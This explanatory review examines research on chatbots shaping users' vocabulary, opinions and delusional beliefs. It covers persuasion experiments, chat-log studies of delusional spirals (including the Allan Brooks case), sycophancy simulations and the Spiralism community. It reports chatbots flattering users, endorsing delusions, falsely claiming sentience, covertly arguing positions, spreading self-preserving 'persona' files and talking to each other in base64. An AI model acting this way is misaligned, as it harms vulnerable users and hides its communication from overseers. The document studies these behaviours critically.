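Random assignment makes this result convincing. Suppose that 80% of people say "cup" and 20% say "mug", whatever the chatbot says. If half of them played with a chatbot that says "cup" and half with one that says "mug", the first group would match its chatbot 80% of the time and the second 20%. The average would be 50%, so the chatbot's words and the alternatives would be equally common. A passing fashion for "mug" would affect both groups alike, so it can't explain the gap of 35 percentage points, which was caused by the chatbot's wording for these people.

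The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasted, because everything happened in one sitting and nobody checked whether participants still said "mug" the next day. Yakura's team interpret the result as "entrenchment", meaning that repeated exposure strengthens a word in long-term memory, but they acknowledge that a single session captures only an early signal of this. The final task was also a lot like the game, so participants may have reused "mug" when describing a picture for somebody else because the word had just helped them find the right one. Recording the same people a week later, talking about something unrelated, would be a harder test.

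Participants also already knew both words, and getting someone to say "mug" instead of "cup" is presumably easier than getting them to say "delve" for the first time. But a regular ChatGPT user in 2023 might have seen "delve" far more than four times.

### Comparing a chatbot with a human partner

People also pick up words from each other. Yakura's team say the effect they found is about as large as those in studies of human conversation, but their experiment had no human partner. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI*, Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026) had 78 university students of German look for differences between pictures of a haunted house, once with a classmate and once with an OpenAI voice model. The students had first described a picture alone, which gave the researchers a baseline for their vocabulary. A new word counted as picked up if the partner had said it first.

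The AI talked much more than the classmates did, which makes the comparison difficult. The researchers had told it to keep to one or two sentences at a time, but students spoke for only 37% of the session, compared with 48% when they talked to a classmate. The AI introduced about 80 new words on average, and the classmates about 36.

A simple count of the words students picked up is biased toward the AI, which gave them more new words to choose from, while percentages are biased toward classmates. Students picked up 9.3% of the AI's new words and 16.2% of their classmates', but a student who only has time to reuse six new words will have a lower percentage with the more talkative partner, since six is 7.5% of 80 but 17% of 36. When Scheinberg's team adjusted for the number of new words and for how much the student spoke, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

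The results were clearer for grammar. The team looked at constructions such as a preposition followed by the right case, and counted only those among the partner's last 15, so that the AI and the classmate supplied the same amount of material. Students reused an average of 5.2 constructions from the AI and 3.2 from a classmate, and the difference remained after further adjustments.

Even so, the partners differed in how they spoke as well as how much. The AI used complete, regular sentences, while the classmates were still learning German. Both partners were also talking about the same kind of scene as the student, so a student who says "Teppich" (carpet) after the partner does may just have seen a carpet. Assigning the partner's synonyms at random, as Yakura's team did, would have dealt with this problem. The study therefore doesn't show that people copy a machine more readily than they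 copy a person.

### Writing with an opinionated model

Experiments on belief change began separately from those on word adoption. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, which the researchers had set to suggest continuations arguing that social media is either good or bad. Everyone then answered a survey about their own views.

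Of the people who wrote alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who used the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted it by 0.19 in the other direction. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced.

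The effect on the posts was about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice the effect on the survey answers. Anyone who judged these people's opinions from their posts would have greatly overestimated how far the assistant changed their minds.

Even the survey may overstate the change, because a person who has just written a post in praise of social media might want to sound consistent a few minutes later. Jakesch's team didn't ask for opinions before the task, since people who had stated a view might have stuck to it. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair. But the team didn't survey participants again later, so the experiment can't show whether the new opinions lasted.

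Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Mor Naaman from the earlier study, extended this work to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons in two experiments with more than 2,500 participants. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, opinions shifted whether the researchers told people about the bias beforehand, afterwards or not at all.

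The shift also appeared among people who hadn't accepted any of the suggested text, so searching their essays for the model's phrases would have missed it. This group was self-selected, but in the 2023 experiment, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that happened here too, the people who rejected every suggestion probably started out further from the AI's position, which makes their shift more striking.

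In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how writers can take up a suggested idea without its wording. They interviewed 19 people about writing with such an assistant, one of whom said, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." They also analysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment, sorting suggestions and posts into 20 topics. Seeing at least one suggestion about a topic was associated with about four times the odds of covering it, and 1.65 times the odds when they counted only text that people had typed themselves.

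Some of that correlation must come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the assistant continues whatever the writer has started. Someone already writing about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. But people randomly assigned the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction and loneliness than people assigned to write alone, and the assistant was the only systematic difference between those groups.

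When a theme keeps coming up among a model's users, some of them may disagree with the model's output on it. Two of the interviewees took up the assistant's points to argue against them.

### How far one conversation can move people

Other researchers have told models to persuade people openly, whereas nobody set out to argue in these writing experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

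A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted people's views by 11.8 points compared with a control group. In the first of the three experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written. When the team contacted those participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Much of the persuasion came from facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Telling a model to give information and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations with more checkable claims also tended to persuade people more, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

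Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved people's views 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. But when the team limited the AI to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had since received coaching.

Using a model's recurring phrases to look for persuasion could miss people who were persuaded by facts. A person who changes their mind because of a statistic about hospital waiting times will probably repeat the statistic, if they repeat anything. They have no particular reason to repeat an adjective the model uses often.

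There is less evidence about moral views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was still detectable after two weeks. However, the follow-up comparison included only about 45 people and barely reached statistical significance, so it needs repeating.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Researchers chose the topic in all of these experiments. In daily life, a chatbot pushing an opinion has to wait for the topic to come up or raise it unprompted and risk annoying the user, as Grok did with South Africa. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much difference this makes.

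The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For eight weeks, one group used a version that the researchers had told to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. They told it to do so in passing, only where the subject fitted naturally, and at most once in a relevant session. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

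Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would produce a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. The 95% interval for the hidden effect just reaches zero, so the hidden persuasion may have had no effect.

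One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the first group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news page and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. If hidden persuasion affected only the people who saw a mention, its effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.60, or 0.057 standard deviations. This is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so passing remarks must also be much less persuasive than a proper discussion.

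Part of the gap comes from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the passing remarks were weeks old. If that effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in the British study, about 0.14 would remain after a month, which is still four times the hidden effect.

Hidden persuasion worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In an earlier week, the researchers told the chatbot to take either a favourable or a balanced view of social media, then paid participants to discuss the subject with it. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

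These results suggest that a model's words should spread more easily than its political opinions. A model can use "delve" in an answer on any topic, but it can only argue about basic income when something related comes up, so a regular user might see the word hundreds of times for every remark about the policy. Views that can come up in any conversation, such as that the user is brilliant or that the chatbot is conscious, might be an exception.

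### Do people who adopt the words also adopt the views?

None of these experiments measured both whether people later used a model's words unprompted and whether the model had changed those same people's beliefs about the subject. Yakura's team did not ask for opinions, and saying "mug" instead of "cup" does not express an opinion about the object. The persuasion experiments measured opinions but did not check whether participants later used the model's words. Someone who comes to support basic income after talking to a chatbot can explain why in their own words.

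The 2023 writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues comes closest to measuring word adoption and belief change together, because it recorded both which suggestions each person accepted and what they said in the survey. They report that the model strongly influenced people who accepted suggestions often. But accepting a suggested sentence with a keypress doesn't show that someone has adopted its wording as their own. People who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more of its suggestions, so their agreement may have come before they accepted them.

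The study of German learners did measure uptake, but it compared uptake with satisfaction rather than belief change. Students who picked up more of the AI's words or grammar were not more satisfied with it as a partner, though the analysis covered only 55 students and could have missed a modest link.

Word adoption and belief change may be connected. One person interviewed by Bhat and colleagues said that the assistant's vocabulary made it sound like somebody who had researched the topic, and "that's why I kinda started believing in it". People who read a chatbot's answers closely may also be more likely to absorb both the wording and the argument.

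An experiment could test this by combining the two kinds of study. Suppose a chatbot discusses a plan to charge drivers for entering a city centre. The researchers would randomly assign its position (for or against) and, separately, its vocabulary (one word from each of several pairs of synonyms). They would ask participants for their opinions before the conversation, right after it and a month later. They would also record each participant talking to another person without the AI, and count how often the participant used each word from those pairs. A control group would discuss something else with the chatbot.

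Comparing the two positions would show how far the chatbot had changed people's opinions, and comparing the two vocabularies would show how far they had picked up its words. The new information would come from checking whether the same people did both. Suppose 1,000 people talk to the chatbot, 600 pick up its words and 200 change their minds. If the two are unrelated, about 120 people will do both. Then 20% of those who picked up the words have changed their minds, and so have 20% of those who didn't, so you can't use a person's words to judge whether their beliefs have changed. If 180 people do both, 30% of those who picked up the words have changed their minds, compared with 5% of those who didn't, and the words are a useful warning sign.

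Adopted phrases could be a warning sign of belief change without causing it, since close attention to the chatbot might explain both. To find out whether words can change opinions by themselves, researchers would need to test words that carry a judgment. They could have a chatbot describe the same plan to all participants without arguing for either side, calling it a "congestion charge" for half of them and a "driving tax" for the rest, and then compare the two groups' opinions of the plan.

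## Chat logs and the direction of influence

Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, so to find out whether chatbots help cause delusions, they have to study existing conversations. Chat logs show who wrote what and in what order, unlike word counts from podcasts or news articles. If a user tells a chatbot on Tuesday that it is conscious, and the chatbot first describes itself as conscious on Thursday, the user can't have got the idea from that description. If the chatbot's description came first, the user may have got the idea from it or from somewhere else.

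### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that they had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. Many belonged to a support group, the Human Line Project, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. One person supplied 121,415 messages and another only 125. The two heaviest users account for almost half of the messages, so any percentage of all messages depends heavily on a few people.

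After reading the logs, the team drew up 28 codes, each for something a message might do, such as endorse a delusion or express romantic interest. Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on the codes for its speaker, using the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, restated what the user had said in 36.3%, and attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. All 19 users wrote at some point as if the chatbot were sentient.

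To check Gemini's coding, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves, with three people coding each message. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.613 among the people and 0.566 between Gemini and the majority of them. Both values are moderate, and Gemini's errors were mostly false positives. In the half of the messages picked at random, Gemini found the code it was checking for 49 times, while the people found it 25 times. Some of the rates above could therefore be about twice what human readers would have found.

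The sample also cannot show how common any of this is among chatbot users, because Moore's team looked for people who felt harmed and dropped the logs that showed no sign of delusion.

The team also found that in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. The chatbot may have been following the user's lead, but a declaration of love often comes in the middle of a romantic conversation, and the chatbot may already have been affectionate for an hour. To work out who is influencing whom, an analysis has to account for what both sides wrote earlier.

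### Four paths of influence

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, attempted this with logs from the same 19 people. They labeled each message yes or no for whether it endorsed a delusion, which they defined as apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, excluding jokes and fiction. They found that 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion.

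Their statistical model uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether the next message will be delusional. Influence can run along four paths: from the user to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the user, and from each side to its own later messages. For a user's message, the equation is:

ln(odds of delusion) = *a* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

Here *a* is the user's starting level, *z*₁ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and *z*₂ is the remaining influence of the user's own earlier delusional messages. Each *β* is the strength of a path. The equation for a chatbot's message has the same form.

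Every delusional message adds 1 to the *z* of each path it feeds. At each turn, *z* then shrinks to e^(−*λ*) times its size, where *λ* is the path's decay rate. A turn is one message from the side that receives the influence. A single delusional message therefore adds *β*e^(−*λt*) to the log-odds of the *t*-th message after it. The half-life is the number of turns the influence takes to fall by half.

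| Path | Strength (*β*) | Decay (*λ*) | Half-life in turns | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's influence on the chatbot starts out more than four times as strong as the chatbot's influence on the user, but it fades faster. The two are equal when:

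5.68e^(−1.51*t*) = 1.25e^(−0.86*t*)

Solving for *t* gives ln(5.68 / 1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86), or about 2.3 turns.

At the level of whole messages, a delusional message from the user multiplies the odds of delusion in the chatbot's next three messages by 3.5, 1.32 and 1.06, respectively. A delusional message from the chatbot multiplies the odds in the user's next three messages by 1.7, 1.25 and 1.10. The chatbot's influence is therefore larger from the third message onwards, but by then both effects have almost disappeared.

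If a conversation has contained nothing delusional so far, the chance that a typical user's next message is delusional is about 4.8%. One delusional message from the chatbot raises it to about 7.9%. For a typical chatbot, one delusional message from the user raises the chance that its next message is delusional from about 7.1% to 21%.

The table's last column seems to conflict with this, because the chatbots' average influence on users (0.38) is higher than the users' average influence on chatbots (0.24). The slower decay is part of the reason, but the chatbots also wrote more than twice as many delusional messages (59,822 against 27,677). A single user message still had more influence than a single chatbot message, with a total effect over all later turns of about 1.6 against 0.9. The margins of error for the table's two averages also overlap, so their order is uncertain.

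The chatbot's influence on itself has by far the largest average, 1.09, which corresponds to tripling the odds. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because a user may start a delusion, which the chatbot then sustains by staying consistent with what it has already written. If they are right, chatbots would need to be able to retract false claims they have already endorsed, as well as flatter users less.

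### Prediction and cause

To test whether the chatbots influenced the users at all, Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user and refitted the model. In this reduced version, the chatbot can echo the user's delusions but cannot affect them. The full version fitted the logs much better. Twice the difference in log-likelihood, the usual measure of fit, was 2,988. The full version has three extra parameters, so any value above about 16 would have been significant at the 0.001 level.

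The chatbot's messages help predict what the user will write next, even after controlling for the user's own earlier messages. Economists call this Granger causality, but despite the name it is a test of prediction. Mehta and colleagues describe their result as temporal dependence. Influence would produce this pattern, but other things can too.

Suppose someone sleeps badly and spends all of Wednesday discussing a theory of telepathy with a chatbot. Both the user and the chatbot will write more delusional messages that day, and each one's messages will predict the other's. The statistical model accounts for differences between people but not for changes in one person from day to day. It also resets every influence to zero when a new conversation starts. If a user wakes up still convinced of last night's theory and opens a new chat, the model leaves out that conviction, and its estimate of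 the chatbot's influence may include some of the conviction's effect.

The labels could add to the problem. The program that labelled each message also saw the three before it, so it might have counted a bare "yes, exactly" as delusional because of the preceding chatbot message. People who checked the labels agreed with only about two-thirds of those that marked a user's message as delusional. The researchers also point out that a label describes a message's text, not how firmly anyone believes it.

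Neither study traces phrases. A message about telepathy and a message about a new branch of mathematics get the same label, so the model can't distinguish a user who is developing an old idea from one who is repeating an idea the chatbot has just supplied. That would require following a particular phrase through the log.

### A first-use test

The obvious way to do this is to check who used the phrase first. A careful version would have four steps:

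1. Choose the phrase and its likely misspellings before looking at who used it.
2. Find each side's first use of it in everything that passed between them, including other conversations, uploaded files and saved instructions.
3. If the chatbot used it first, count the user's later uses, leaving out quotations and pasted text.
4. Look for the phrase outside the chat, preferably in the user's speech.

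The test works best on invented or very rare phrases, because chatbots often write much more than their users. If a chatbot writes ten times as many words as the user and both use "resonance" at the same rate per word, the chatbot will use it first about ten times out of 11, even if neither influences the other. This isn't a problem for an invented name, because the user and the chatbot are very unlikely to come up with it separately.

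The log also has to be complete. ChatGPT exports a conversation as a tree, which gets a new branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for a different answer. Moore's team kept one branch of each tree. That is reasonable for counting messages, but it could lose the first use of a phrase, since a user may read the phrase in an answer and then replace that answer. The team also left out messages that are hidden from users but can affect the chatbot's replies.

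Moore and colleagues' summaries of the 19 logs suggest that the test would give different answers in different cases. One chatbot proposed a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user then helped develop. Another user invented the greeting "the wave is fleeting" to check the chatbot's identity. A third user asked for a ritual message to preserve the chatbot's personality and pasted the resulting text into several conversations. A simple word search would count all the pasted text as the user's own words.

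### Who named "chronoarithmics"?

Enough of Allan Brooks's chat log is public to try the test. In May 2025 Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent about three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics called chronoarithmics. He is now suing OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has studied the whole exchange, and several other accounts quote from it.

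In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Brooks's lawyers allege that ChatGPT came up with the name. Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) also attributes it to ChatGPT. Futurism, retelling a New York Times report, calls it a phrase that Brooks and ChatGPT "had coined together". The complaint presents one side of a lawsuit, but the name probably came from ChatGPT.

ChatGPT supplied the name, but the idea behind it seems to have come from Brooks. After reading about pi, he remarked that the usual mathematics seemed "like a 2D approach to a 4D world", and according to Milton, he then suggested that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT praised the remark as "incredibly insightful" and elaborated on the suggestion. When Brooks later asked what else the theory could do, ChatGPT suggested cryptography, and it soon made the most alarming claim, that the two of them had broken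 the encryption that protects banks and governments.

This kind of joint invention seems to be common in such cases. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who described similar episodes. In a recurring pattern, the person and the chatbot built up a theory or project together while the chatbot praised the person's ideas. The interviews overlap with Moore's sample, so they are not fully separate evidence. If a theory grows in this way, the first-use test has to be applied to each part, and the results may differ.

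Brooks passed the name on. Milton quotes his LinkedIn message to cryptography experts, which begins, "I have developed a mathematical framework called Chronoarithmics". Although this looks like uptake, ChatGPT may have written the message. ChatGPT had prepared the documents that Brooks sent to government agencies, and his lawyers say it helped him draft his warning emails.

A spelling mistake might be better evidence. Futurism reports that Brooks accidentally wrote "chromoarithmics" while sending out his warnings, and that ChatGPT then adopted the new spelling. Somebody who misspells a word has probably typed it rather than pasted it, so the mistake would suggest that Brooks had taken up the word himself. ChatGPT's use of the misspelling would also be a small case of the chatbot following the user. But Milton attributes the varying spellings to ChatGPT. The full log should show who made the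 mistake first.

There is much less doubt that Brooks believed in the theory. He warned the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about it, and he started peeking through his curtains because he expected a black van to come for him. His lawyers say he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and got reassurance every time. On 24 May he described the theory to Gemini as a hypothetical case, and Gemini put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%". After he had spent another half an hour passing each chatbot's arguments to the other, he no longer believed it. (When he had asked Gemini earlier, in a more leading way, the reply had compared him to Einstein.)

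Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT probably caused his belief, though nobody can rerun those weeks without them to check. The claim about encryption came from ChatGPT, he kept taking his doubts back to it, and he stopped believing the claim soon after another source firmly contradicted it.

Brooks no longer believes in "chronoarithmics", but his lawyers use the word in his lawsuit. Counting how often he has said it since May 2025 would measure how often he tells the story.

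One case also can't show whether a model gives the same phrases to users who don't know each other. According to Milton, ChatGPT told Brooks that humanity was living in the "age of emergence". Moore and colleagues quote a chatbot message about "the age of conscious emergence". The chatbots may have given two people nearly the same phrase, but both quotations could also come from one person's log, because Moore's participants include people whose stories had appeared in the media, and the researchers thank Brooks for putting them in touch with participants. It is similarly unclear, on a larger scale, whether the spiral themes shared in online communities arose independently.

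### Simulated users

Real chat logs come from people who choose to share them, and researchers can't assign those people a personality or their chatbot a style. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) assigned both by having language models play the users as well as the assistants in 23,400 conversations of up to ten exchanges each. They recorded when each side wrote as though the assistant had a mind, which includes a user asking "What do you think?", but they did not measure delusion.

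The assistants wrote about themselves as having a mind 10.9 percentage points more often after a user's message that had treated them that way than after one that hadn't. For users replying to assistants, the same difference was only 2.1 points. So from one message to the next, the assistants followed the users more than the reverse, as in Mehta's analysis of real logs. However, "What do you think?" and a reply that begins "I think" both count as attributing a mind to the assistant, so part of the gap comes from assistants simply answering the question.

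When the researchers instructed the assistants to be sycophantic, meaning to agree with users and put their comfort first, the share of assistant messages in which the assistants attributed minds to themselves rose by 15.2 percentage points. The share of simulated users' messages containing such attributions rose by only 1.0 point. Real people may respond more. Yan and colleagues cite a study that ran simulations and human participants in parallel, in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the people. The share of user messages containing attributions also ranged from 17.8% to 52.9%, depending on which model played the user. The conversations were only ten exchanges long, so they poorly represent use like that of Brooks, who allegedly spent 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days.

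### Belief change without shared wording

A chatbot that only follows the user can still change what the user believes. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues demonstrated this with a mathematical simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). A simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are in the simulation, and starts out giving that a 50% probability. In each of 100 rounds, the user says either that vaccines are safe or that they aren't, choosing at random with probabilities that match their current belief. The chatbot replies with a piece of evidence, and the user revises the belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

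An impartial chatbot picks a true piece of evidence at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever evidence best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.

Evidence for a view has a 60% chance of turning up if the view is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so a user who trusts the chatbot multiplies the odds of the view by 1.5 each time the chatbot supports it. The user starts at even odds and needs odds of 99 to 1 to be 99% sure. That takes 12 more pieces of evidence for one side than for the other, since 1.5¹² is about 130.

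Very few users of an impartial chatbot ever became 99% sure of the false answer. With a completely sycophantic chatbot, half of them did, and the other half became sure of the true answer. The opinion a user happens to voice first has an advantage, because the chatbot's support makes the user more likely to voice it again. With these numbers, users end up sure of the opinion they voiced first about three times out of four.

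The result from Chandra and colleagues shows that a search for shared wording can miss large changes in belief, although they don't discuss phrases themselves. If 1,000 undecided users talked to the completely sycophantic chatbot, about 500 would become sure that vaccines are safe and about 500 would become sure that they are dangerous. Every user's belief would have changed a great deal, but the average would still be about 50%, and the users would have no slogan in common because the chatbot repeated each user's own opinion. They would have even less in common if each had started with a different private theory, as Brooks did. This may not even count as steering, because the changes have no overall direction except towards certainty.

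There may also be no false claim to trace, because a chatbot can mislead someone just by choosing which facts to mention. When Chandra and colleagues restricted the sycophantic chatbot to true statements, fewer users ended up sure of the false answer, but still more than with an impartial chatbot.

Real chatbots don't agree with everything. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models respond sycophantically between 50% and 70% of the time. Chatbots also add material, as ChatGPT did when it named Brooks's theory. Their messages to different users might still share some content, such as the assurance that the user isn't crazy, but users have little reason to repeat that to other people.

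## Spiralism and shared language in online communities

In Spiralism, shared wording and changed belief appear together, whereas the simulated users in the study by Chandra and colleagues changed their beliefs without coming to share any wording. In the spring of 2025, people on Reddit and other sites began announcing that their chatbots had "awakened". Their posts repeatedly mentioned spirals, recursion and flames, and many of these users believed that their chatbot was conscious. If a model led people who had never met to use the same words and hold the same belief, this would be an unusually clear case of steering.

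### Lopez's investigation

Most descriptions of Spiralism go back to one investigation, Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez, a software engineer, describes going through "hundreds if not thousands" of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out what chatbots were getting their users to do. She found and recorded the cases by hand because she didn't want to give an AI the chance to sabotage the work.

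Lopez calls the characters these chatbots take on Spiral Personas. In their messages, "the Spiral" stands for AI unity, self-awareness and growth, and "recursion" means roughly the same thing. "The Flame" is the AI's self-awareness, often written as a triangle, the alchemical symbol for fire, and the user may get the title "Flamebearer". "The Ache" seems to be the pain of losing all continuity when a chat ends. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* adds "resonance", "lattice", "harmonics" and "fractals", and quotes Rolling Stone's view that such terms serve as "atmospheric texture" with no consistent meaning. People can share words like these without agreeing about anything, and Lopez isn't sure whether the users share an ideology or just similar themes.

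The typical case Lopez describes is a composite. It starts in April 2025 with an ordinary Reddit account, sometimes long dormant, whose user reports that an AI has awakened. In May the user introduces the AI to the forums with a short preamble and a long manifesto that the chatbot wrote. The two now call themselves a "dyad", and the user gradually stops posting about earlier interests. A project follows in June. By July the chatbot is writing almost every comment, and some users paste messages back and forth so that their personas can talk to each other. From August, many people gradually return to their earlier topics. Lopez says that the timing varied a lot and that she put the stages in this order partly for the sake of the story.

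Users often combined several kinds of project. They wrote and tested seed prompts, which are texts meant to bring out a Spiral Persona in someone else's chatbot. They compiled "spores", files that describe a particular persona so that it can reappear in a new chat or a different model. They set up subreddits, Discord servers and websites, campaigned for AI rights, and published manifestos, many openly intended for future models' training data. In one exchange, two chatbots switched to base64, a standard encoding that people can't read at a glance. Lopez decoded it and found rules about non-violence. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, her March 2026 follow-up, also quotes a publicity plan from that exchange for three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two Medium articles a week.

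### From 115 cases to 10,000

In the comments under her post, Lopez says she had recorded 115 cases of Spiralism, all on Reddit and not all involving delusions. She had looked through about half of a directory of relevant subreddits, and she knew of similar groups on X, Facebook, Discord and LinkedIn. From this she guessed there were between 2,000 and 10,000 cases, "though I'm not at all confident of that estimate". News reports often say there were about 10,000, the upper end of her range.

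In August 2026, TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* reported that Lopez had estimated about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, and warned that the number was uncertain. Loupia's *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (2026) left out this warning and said that Lopez had "recensé" (recorded) about 10,000. It thus presented the top of a guessed range as a count, 87 times larger than the real one.

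The guess could be too high or too low. One commenter pointed out that most people post little or nothing online, so the visible cases might be a small part of a much larger total, perhaps a million. But if the personas are good at getting their users to post, few cases would be hidden. By Lopez's figure of 800 million ChatGPT users, 10,000 cases would be one user in 80,000.

Lopez's description of how common projects are has also changed. In September 2025 she called them "a very consistent development", but in March 2026 she put them at about 30% of cases. CivAI doesn't give the number of cases behind the percentage. If it was the original 115, about 35 users had a project, and the margin of error would be at least eight percentage points either way. The true share is probably lower, because a user who starts a subreddit is much easier to find than one who chats in private.

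### Did the themes come from the model?

Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few in the months that followed, and a surge at the start of April. Most cases seemed to begin with GPT-4o. The themes reminded her of the "spiritual bliss" state that copies of Claude reached when they talked to each other.

The starting date is not entirely clear. In February 2025, two months before the surge, Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* reported that an AI-made religion was attracting devotees and had its own crypto token. Commenters on Lopez's post pointed to earlier related cases, including Microsoft's Sydney chatbot and the engineer Blake Lemoine's conversations with Google's LaMDA. One commenter had described in 2024 how language models kept returning to dreams, webs, the void and recursion when they wrote about themselves. Lopez replied that the new element was the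 whole course of a case, and she reworded her claim.

These precedents make it more plausible that the imagery came from models, since several models produced similar imagery before there was a community to copy it from. They also make it harder to attribute the imagery to GPT-4o in particular. Because people had posted the older examples online, both users and newer models could have learned from them.

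GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, so its release can't explain a surge eleven months later. OpenAI updated the model on 27 March 2025, gave ChatGPT the ability to remember past chats on 10 April, and released the notoriously flattering version in the last week of April. Lopez favours the March update as the explanation because the surge came before the memory feature. She thinks OpenAI may already have been testing memory, but doubts that the tests were large enough to cause the surge.

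That reasoning is sound if the dates are right. But the two updates were only 14 days apart, and many of the dates come from users recalling when their chatbot had awakened. Lopez has not published a count of new cases by day or week. If people typically misremember the date by a week or two, either update could have caused the surge. Both may also have contributed. The March version might have been more likely to bring up mystical themes, and memory would have let each new chat continue from where the last one ended, as some users say happened.

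The share of cases that began with GPT-4o is informative only when compared with the model's share of use. If GPT-4o handled 60% of all chatbot conversations, its rate of cases per conversation would match that of other models if 60% of cases began with it, and would be six times theirs if 90% did. Lopez says "the vast majority" of cases began with GPT-4o and cites an estimate that it answered 65% of ChatGPT queries, so its rate was probably higher. However, she usually inferred the model from circumstantial evidence.

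Her strongest point is that she found no direct report of another model "waking up" for someone who hadn't used ChatGPT first. She did find a case in which the user apparently used only DeepSeek, a Chinese model. It also started at the beginning of April, although an OpenAI update can't have changed DeepSeek. This single case may be a coincidence, but it's what you would expect if talk of awakened chatbots was spreading at the time.

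The withdrawal of GPT-4o also provides suggestive evidence. OpenAI withdrew the model on 7 August 2025, and Lopez noticed a cooling off. By March 2026, about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about spirals. But OpenAI had brought the model back within days, and people often abandon new hobbies, so a comparison with other enthusiasts' accounts would help. OpenAI retired GPT-4o again in February 2026, and posts then fell sharply, according to TechRepublic's summary of a report by The Verge. Even so, about half of Lopez's original accounts were still devoted to the subject. Those users had either taken up the themes themselves or moved them to another model.

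### Comparing users' themes with self-play

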